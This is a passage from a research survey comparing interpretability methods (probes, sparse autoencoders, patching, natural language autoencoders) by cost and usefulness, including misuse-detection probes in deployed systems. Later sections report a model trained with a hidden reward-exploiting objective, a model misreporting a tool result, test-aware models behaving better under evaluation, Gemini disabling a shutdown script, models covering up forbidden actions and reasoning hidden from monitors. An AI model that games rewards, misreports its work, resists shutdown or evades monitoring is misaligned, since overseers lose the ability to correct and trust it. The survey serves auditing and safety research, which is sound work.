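These estimates fit the experience of Mueller and colleagues, who left out any method that took more than a week. That excluded exact edge patching on Gemma and Llama. Their training set for the indirect-object task has 10,000 prompts, and exact patching on all of them would take about nine days for Gemma even at the assumed speed. The learned-mask method ran into memory limits instead. Integrated gradients with five steps needs about 16 forward-pass equivalents per pair, or 16 seconds for 1,000 pairs on Gemma. The extra seconds are usually worth it, given how much the method improved circuits for some models.

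Distributed alignment search (DAS) falls between these extremes. Mueller and colleagues trained it on about 30,000 examples for their task about cities. If each example takes as much compute as four forward passes on a 20-token prompt, training takes about two minutes for one variable at one layer and token position, or just under an hour for all 26 layers. They saved memory by learning only the k directions they needed instead of the full rotation matrix, which would have 5.3 million entries at Gemma's width.

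### Monitoring every token

Probes have their largest cost advantage in monitoring, because the model has already computed the activations. The table compares several ways to monitor Gemma.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Compared with running Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 4,608 | about one millionth |
| Linear probe on all 26 layers | 120,000 | 0.002% |
| Full SAE encoder at one layer | 340 million | 6.5% |
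| Full SAE encoders at all 26 layers | 8.8 billion | 170% |
| A second model of the same size | 5.2 billion | 100% |

Someone who needs only one latent may not have to run the whole encoder. Wu and colleagues point out that a latent in a JumpReLU SAE can be computed separately, with the same amount of compute as a linear probe, because each latent has its own activation threshold. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends on all the others, so monitoring even one requires running the full encoder.

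Patching is impractical for monitoring traffic because each check would need a suitable counterfactual prompt and at least one more run of the model.

### Data and labour

With GPU time this cheap, the main cost of a probe is often its labelled examples. Wu and colleagues spent less than $0.00006 on a language model for each example in AxBench. The 144 training examples for one concept cost less than a cent, and those for 16,000 concepts less than $140. The true figures are lower because all the concepts share the same negative examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised directions can match SAEs in scale at a lower cost. Users can also add a new concept without retraining the rest.

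That price applies only to concepts that a language model can illustrate reliably. Labels cost much more when they require expert judgement, for example to distinguish attacking a computer system from testing its defences.

SAEs need no labels for training, but their latents need descriptions afterwards. Suppose a language model reads and writes 2,000 tokens to describe each latent, at $0.50 per million tokens. Describing all 73,728 latents would then cost about $74, three times as much as Korznikov and colleagues' 12 hours of training. Doing this for 26 layers would cost about $1,900. Testing each description on new passages would add to the cost, but researchers can reduce it by describing only the latents that turn up in their experiments.

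The human labour in patching is in writing matched prompts. Mueller and colleagues built their indirect-object sentences from 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places, and made eight counterfactual versions of each sentence. They checked by hand the words a language model had suggested, and made sure every name was a single token in all four models. Such templates are possible only for simple tasks. The school science questions vary too much in wording, so there they changed only the order and labels of the answers, and left out counterfactuals that change the meaning.

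MIB's tests of variables use only pairs on which the model answers both prompts correctly, so the work spent on other pairs is wasted. Gemma answered all the original multiple-choice questions about colours correctly, but only 70% of the versions with randomly chosen answer letters.

Checking a method against a known answer can also take a lot of compute. Mueller and colleagues' tiny model with a known circuit took 70 hours to train, almost six times as long as one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took. The tiny model was trained on an H100, which is a faster GPU than the A100.

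### When does an SAE repay its training?

An SAE can save money if it answers enough questions that would otherwise each need a new probe. If F is the fixed cost of training and describing the SAE, c is the cost of a new supervised direction, and s is the cost of answering the same question with the SAE, the SAE breaks even after

n = F / (c − s)

questions. Suppose the user can find the right latent for free by searching the descriptions, so s = 0. The table shows how many concepts the user must look up before the SAE becomes cheaper, using an assumed price of 10 cents for each human label.

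| Fixed cost of one SAE | Synthetic examples (0.9 cents per concept) | Human labels ($14.40 per concept) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million tokens, no descriptions: $24 | 2,700 | 2 |
| 500 million tokens, with descriptions: $98 | 11,000 | 7 |
| 8 billion tokens, with descriptions: $458 | 51,000 | 32 |

The price of labels matters far more to this comparison than the price of GPU time. A well-trained SAE would repay its cost after a few dozen concepts if the alternative used human labels, but only after 51,000 concepts, equal to more than two thirds of its latents, if the alternative used synthetic examples.

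The calculation is too favourable to SAEs, because searching by description often finds a poor latent. In AxBench, latents chosen by their descriptions detected concepts far less well than latents chosen with the 144 labelled examples, and those did slightly worse than ordinary probes. If a user needs the labelled examples to choose a latent, choosing it costs at least as much per concept as a probe, so c − s is zero or negative and the SAE never breaks even for detection.

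Someone who downloads a published SAE does not have to train it, so even a small saving per question is worthwhile. But a new model needs new SAEs. The break-even calculation covers only concepts the user can name in advance.

### Patching on a 70-billion-parameter model

A 2023 study at Google DeepMind, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, used activation patching to examine how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. On a 1,024-token prompt, one forward pass takes about 1.4 seconds on the assumed GPU. Patching all 5,120 heads on one pair of prompts would take about two hours, which is practical for a laboratory with many GPUs. Patching each neuron separately at each token position would require 2.7 billion patches and take more than 120 years. Attribution patching would estimate the effects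 of all these patches in about six seconds.

Activation patching therefore worked at this size, as long as the researchers patched large components. They found attention heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer, and could compress the information those heads use into a few dimensions. But their explanation only partly held when they replaced the usual answer letters with random ones. Circuits in GPT-2 small have similar gaps, so the model's size doesn't explain this one.

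Researchers also rely more on approximations as models get larger. These can fail badly on some models, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found when they used attribution patching on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large.

### SAEs for whole model families

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. They covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, including the attention and MLP outputs, and selected layers of Gemma 2 27B. Training them took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which was about 3 × 10²³ operations. At the assumed speed and price, 20% of that is about 175,000 GPU-hours, or $350,000. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute for the SAEs at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

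The project also needed a lot of storage. One activation from Gemma 2 2B takes 4,608 bytes at two bytes per number, so 8 billion activations from a single layer take up 37 terabytes. Storing them lets researchers train several SAEs without rerunning the language model each time. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes).

The successor, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), needed about 110 petabytes and has more than a trillion parameters. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. The only exception to this coverage, according to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, is that cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers, are available only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter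 models.

The number of decoder matrices is a likely reason. If latents at each layer write to that layer and every later one, a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, which is 351 for 26 layers and 1,953 for 62. An ordinary set of transcoders needs only one per layer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, so the larger release does not mean the team has become more confident in the method.

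Companies have also trained SAEs on much more capable models. Korznikov and colleagues cite the 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as successful examples of scaling, but the quality of the SAEs did not clearly keep up. In Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had 34 million latents, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2% in a dictionary with 1 million latents. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with its SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with far less compute.

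AxBench allows a more direct comparison between two sizes of the same model family. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the average detection score of latents with automatic descriptions fell from 0.745 to 0.645. The score barely changed for latents chosen with labels (0.918 and 0.916) or for linear probes (0.943 and 0.938). The 9B dictionaries could apparently still represent the concepts, but the descriptions became less useful. The two models were tested on different concepts, though, so model size may not be the cause.

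### Probes in deployed systems

Companies use probes commercially on very large models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect when a user asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Running these probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same prompts.

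The main problem was prompt length. A standard linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and the probe scores each of those tokens 10 and every other token −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. Using the highest running average instead reduced misses to 2%, but it raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 14%, because a long prompt has many chances to trigger one.

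The researchers' preferred probe computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Although they trained it only on short prompts, it missed just 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training another kind of probe directly on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Even at Gemma 2 2B's width, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 4.6 gigabytes.

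The detailed results in Kramár and colleagues' paper do not support their claim that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested. That probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty is large, so "comparable", which they also use, is a fairer description. Their preferred probe missed 42% of the prompts that another model had rewritten to disguise the attack, twice as many as Flash. When Flash read only the prompts on which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total, the estimated error was lower than for either one alone.

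Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on the activations from every layer of a Claude model. They estimate that for a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096, such a probe takes 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, so reading every layer is worth the small amount of extra computation.

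The researchers tested the full system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries based on the combined score. It used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts to break the system; they had found two in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier. These numbers are too small to show that the new system is safer, but there is no sign that using less compute made it less safe.

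The largest model in these reports is Beam, with 501 billion parameters. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, monitored it with a 350,000-parameter probe. The probe is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. It reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, but this figure doesn't account for the extra GPU that ran the probe.

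The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, when the researchers set the alarm threshold to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless conversations. The probe had an advantage because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels. Labelling was probably the largest expense, since the researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages and each label required several calls to a language model. Even at one cent per label, the data would cost over $10,000, about as much as the estimate for a full set of well-trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

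## Which methods help when nobody knows what to look for?

Labelled passages help only when a developer already knows which behaviour to label, and often nobody does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The researchers could have used a probe or a patching experiment to test a guess about the cause, but they did not yet have a guess to test.

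### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are best suited to problems where nobody knows what to look for. In the tests where SAEs lost to simpler methods, researchers supplied the concept, asking a method to detect basketball players, make a model more sycophantic or remove knowledge about biosecurity. In the successful applications, the method had to find the concepts, such as those that predict whether people will click on a headline or those a model represents while it adds two numbers. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be an ordinary one, such as surprise, if researchers don't yet know that it predicts clicks.

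Supervised methods do so well on known concepts partly because labels let a probe search every direction in the activation space for the best fit, while an SAE is limited to the latents it already has, which leave out some of the activation's information. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction. But a probe detects only the concept its labels define. To find out what predicts clicks, a researcher using probes would have to think of candidate concepts and train a probe for each.

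An SAE can give a researcher a list of concepts that might explain why some headlines get more clicks. She runs the headlines through a language model, computes the SAE's latents, and looks for ones that are more active on popular headlines. A language model then describes those latents. Peng and colleagues give examples of latents from dictionaries trained on news headlines (protests, "how to" questions and economic inequality) and on speeches in Congress (postal reform and people named Katie or Kathryn). She still has to test the chosen concepts on new headlines, because if she screened 10,000 latents unrelated to clicks, about 500 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

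The argument fits the published results well, but the two successful applications support different claims. A researcher can learn about headlines and readers from a concept that predicts clicks, even if the language model never uses the latent, so faithfulness hardly matters for that application. Finding out what a model represents during addition requires interventions, because the question is about the model itself.

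Discovery also depends on parts of the method that have done poorly in tests. Someone without labels has to rely on the automatic descriptions, and in AxBench these often pointed to poor latents when the dictionary contained good ones. The dictionary may also lack many rare features. The argument is therefore not enough to conclude that SAEs will find a hidden problem in a model, and researchers have tested that separately.

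### Searching for a planted flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. The model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Reward models are the systems that score a language model's answers during training.

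The researchers first added synthetic documents to the model's training text, describing an invented Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models. Some are harmless, such as a bias toward recipes that contain chocolate, but one is a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model is knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette.

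Three of four teams succeeded, using SAEs, analysis of the training data and unusual prompts. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. This suggests that access helps, but it is weak evidence for SAEs in particular, because the successful teams had several tools at once.

In later work, Anthropic replaced the human teams with an AI agent and came closer to isolating what the SAE contributes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained on text that left out the synthetic documents. They worry that the SAE here may be a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating passages. If so, an auditor who has the data could search it directly, and one who doesn't would get little help from an SAE trained on ordinary text.

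### From latents to circuits

A list of active latents does not show which of them affect the answer. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, estimates each latent's effect by combining dictionaries with attribution patching. It treats each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term. This sum equals the original activation, so substituting it leaves the model's output unchanged. To estimate a latent's effect, the method applies the attribution patching formula, multiplying the latent's change in value between the two prompts by d · ∇m, where d is the latent's decoder direction. It estimates the error term's effect in a similar way. If that effect is large, part of the mechanism lies outside the dictionary.

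Marks and colleagues used these circuits to repair a biased classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. A person then read descriptions of the latents the classifier used and deleted those related to gender. This made the classifier much more accurate on balanced data. The person had to recognise the unwanted latents, but did not need new, unbiased examples.

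Attribution graphs extend the approach by replacing MLPs with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. An edge between two SAE latents may pass through an MLP, whose response can change from prompt to prompt. Once the MLPs are replaced, and the attention weights and rescaling factors are fixed at their values for the current prompt, one latent affects another only through addition and multiplication by constants. Each edge is then an exact contribution within this substitute model. Error terms make the substitute's output match the original's on that prompt, and researchers remove the weaker nodes and edges to make the graph readable.

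The graph describes the substitute model, so researchers have to check its predictions on the original. They turn a group of latents up or down there and see whether later latents and the answer change as predicted. One of Anthropic's graphs helped to explain why Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The graph showed that a latent for "ends in 91" was already active on the original problem, and that it outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's output.

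These graphs cover only part of what models do. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's researchers replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoders and left out the error terms. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reports that graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. That figure rests on the researchers' judgement of their own graphs, but it is a reason not to treat the published examples as typical.

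### Small changes near the cutoff

An attribution graph for SAE latents can also fail to predict the effect of changing one of its nodes. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) traces this to the cutoff in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents.

Suppose k is 2, and latents A, B and C have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. The SAE keeps A and B. An intervention in the previous layer lowers B's score by 0.2, to 2.8, so C replaces B. B's value falls from 3 to 0, and C's rises from 0 to 2.9. The graph is built on the assumption that the same latents stay active, so it predicts that B will fall to 2.8 and C will stay at 0. This prediction misses nearly all of the change in the two latents' values, even though it is exactly right about the change in B's score.

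In 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept. On average, the latents that entered or left the kept set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in values. On the main pair, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and predicting no change scores 1. Li reduced the error to 0.121 by applying the graph's predictions to every latent's score and then choosing the top k again.

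On subject-verb agreement, Li's corrected values predicted the latents better than the original graph's values did, but predicted the change in the model's output less accurately. When latents near the cutoff swap places, the SAE's reconstruction changes more than the model's own activation does, so some of the fragility comes from the SAE's cutoff rather than from the model.

The cutoff also affects comparisons between graphs. Li found that a graph transferred from one training seed to another loses much of its content if each SAE keeps only its own active latents, and that the lost part lies on latents just below the cutoff. Two SAEs can therefore give different graphs partly because they rank latents slightly differently. A ReLU SAE has no such jumps, and latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change in that case. Li did not measure transcoders or large models, so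 we don't know how large the problem is in Anthropic's graphs. Rerunning the model after each intervention avoids the problem and was also faster than the correction in Li's timings.

### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't use a dictionary. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then approximately reconstructs it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English. Training repeats four steps.

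1. A copy of the language model, called the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. A second copy, called the reconstructor, reads the description and produces a vector. It has only the layers up to the one where the activation came from.
3. The researchers compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction.
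4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by fine-tuning both copies on summaries of text, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. This stage gives an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

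The verbaliser could have learned a code that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The NLA's descriptions did help explain the language switching. They mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in it. In one prompt the obvious cue was "vodka", but the descriptions mentioned Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The evidence for this explanation came from the training data, where they then found such examples.

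### How far to believe the descriptions

NLAs produce false statements at a substantial rate, and further training does not lower it. For example, a description may claim that a passage on Korean history names a particular chronicle when it does not. The researchers used another model to compare such claims with the text. Claims were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

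These checks cover only claims about the text. For a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, there is no known answer to compare against. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it may also infer things that the activation does not contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

Interventions give some support for the NLA's descriptions. When Opus 4.6 had to find a rhyme for "grab it", the description suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then added the difference to the model's activation. The edited rhyme appeared about half the time, though some of the resulting sentences were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect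 on Opus 4.6, although it worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The researchers also tested whether NLAs can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced the suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering the model towards or away from awareness changed the rate in the expected direction.

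This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages mean little by themselves. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test for no good reason, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. On an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it found less awareness than the model expressed openly.

### NLAs and SAEs in the same audit

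Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the hidden motive. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, on general text without the synthetic documents, and gave both to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could also talk to the model and, in some conditions, search its training data. The agent succeeded if its report showed that the model knew that its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon.

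| Training data the agent could search | Adding the NLA | Adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, as search alone did well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none that clearly represented reward-model bias. The NLA's descriptions connected the symptom to its cause by labelling the chocolate as an instance of a known bias, but they did not help the agent find significantly more symptoms. Agents with only the pretraining text did better than agents with all the data, because those with all the data mostly searched the later training stages and overlooked the documents.

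This is the most direct comparison of the two methods for discovery, and SAEs did worse. However, several experimental choices favoured the NLA. Its two halves started as copies of the model under investigation, so their weights already contained information about the invented study. The verbaliser may have been drawing on that information as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone who wants a faithful reading of the activation. The researchers also picked a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias, and explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models. A real auditor would not know which layer to choose. Finally, the comparison covers a single planted flaw whose cause was easy to put into words. The researchers doubt that an NLA would reveal a hidden trigger that the model cannot describe.

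NLAs are also expensive to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 36 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,150, excluding the initial fine-tuning. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, which is roughly the practical limit. Anthropic's Jacobian lens needs less compute because it reads out concepts with one linear map per layer. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that a new version reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

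### Are ordinary neurons legible enough?

Goodfire now argues that researchers can often do without a learned dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay the company presents as a working hypothesis, Cammarata disputes the view that superposition makes neurons unreadable. The main evidence is a comparison with InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata reports that in a model of the same size with a modern architecture, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

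Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Part of the difference comes from how one counts. On Cammarata's account, a neuron may first respond to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might call the neuron polysemantic, but Cammarata counts this as one job that has grown. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such decisions and on how many weak activations one includes.

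Goodfire's more systematic tests appeared in November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token. They report three main results:

- **Sparsity:** removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the MLPs on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%.
- **Few roles:** most neurons have a single computational role or one that matters far more than the rest, judging by how they interact with other neurons.
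- **Useful descriptions:** AI agents wrote descriptions from which a judge model could tell, with 95% accuracy, passages that activate a neuron from random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

The 73% is the most impressive of these figures because it comes from testing a description by its effect on the model. The others are easier to achieve. Random text rarely comes close to fitting a description, so even a vague description can score well against it. A 2.9% rise in loss may also understate the fall in ability, as happened when OpenAI inserted an SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4.

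If the results hold up, using neurons would avoid several problems with SAEs, because neurons need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and do not vary with an SAE's random seed. But a readable neuron is only one part of a computation, and a concept may still be spread over many neurons. Fereidouni and colleagues found that SAE latents separate concepts better than neurons do, although they used other models and methods. Goodfire's tests measure how well descriptions fit neurons, not whether reading neurons would help an auditor find a hidden motive. Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the answer. OpenAI has held talks about acquiring or working with the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

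### What the laboratories have decided

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that this ambitious approach had made disappointing progress, both in their team and elsewhere. Dictionaries still left large errors, other components compensated for ablated ones, and most methods struggled with long reasoning and with models that act over many steps. The team now chooses a practical problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

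One of their examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The researchers already knew which concept they wanted to suppress, so the result fits Peng and colleagues' argument. Nanda and colleagues similarly consider SAEs powerful for unsupervised discovery but inferior to a purpose-built dataset once researchers know what they want to study. Their team had already cut back its work on SAEs because the benefits did not seem to justify the field's investment.

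Discovery does not always require access to activations either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they clarified in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Reading a model's reasoning takes almost no effort, so any new discovery tool should have to outperform it.

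That baseline may be getting weaker, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported a similar loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. If less of a model's thinking appears in its text, developers will need to inspect its activations to notice some problems.

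Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate failures after they happen. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such incidents often requires knowing what the model was representing at the time. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.
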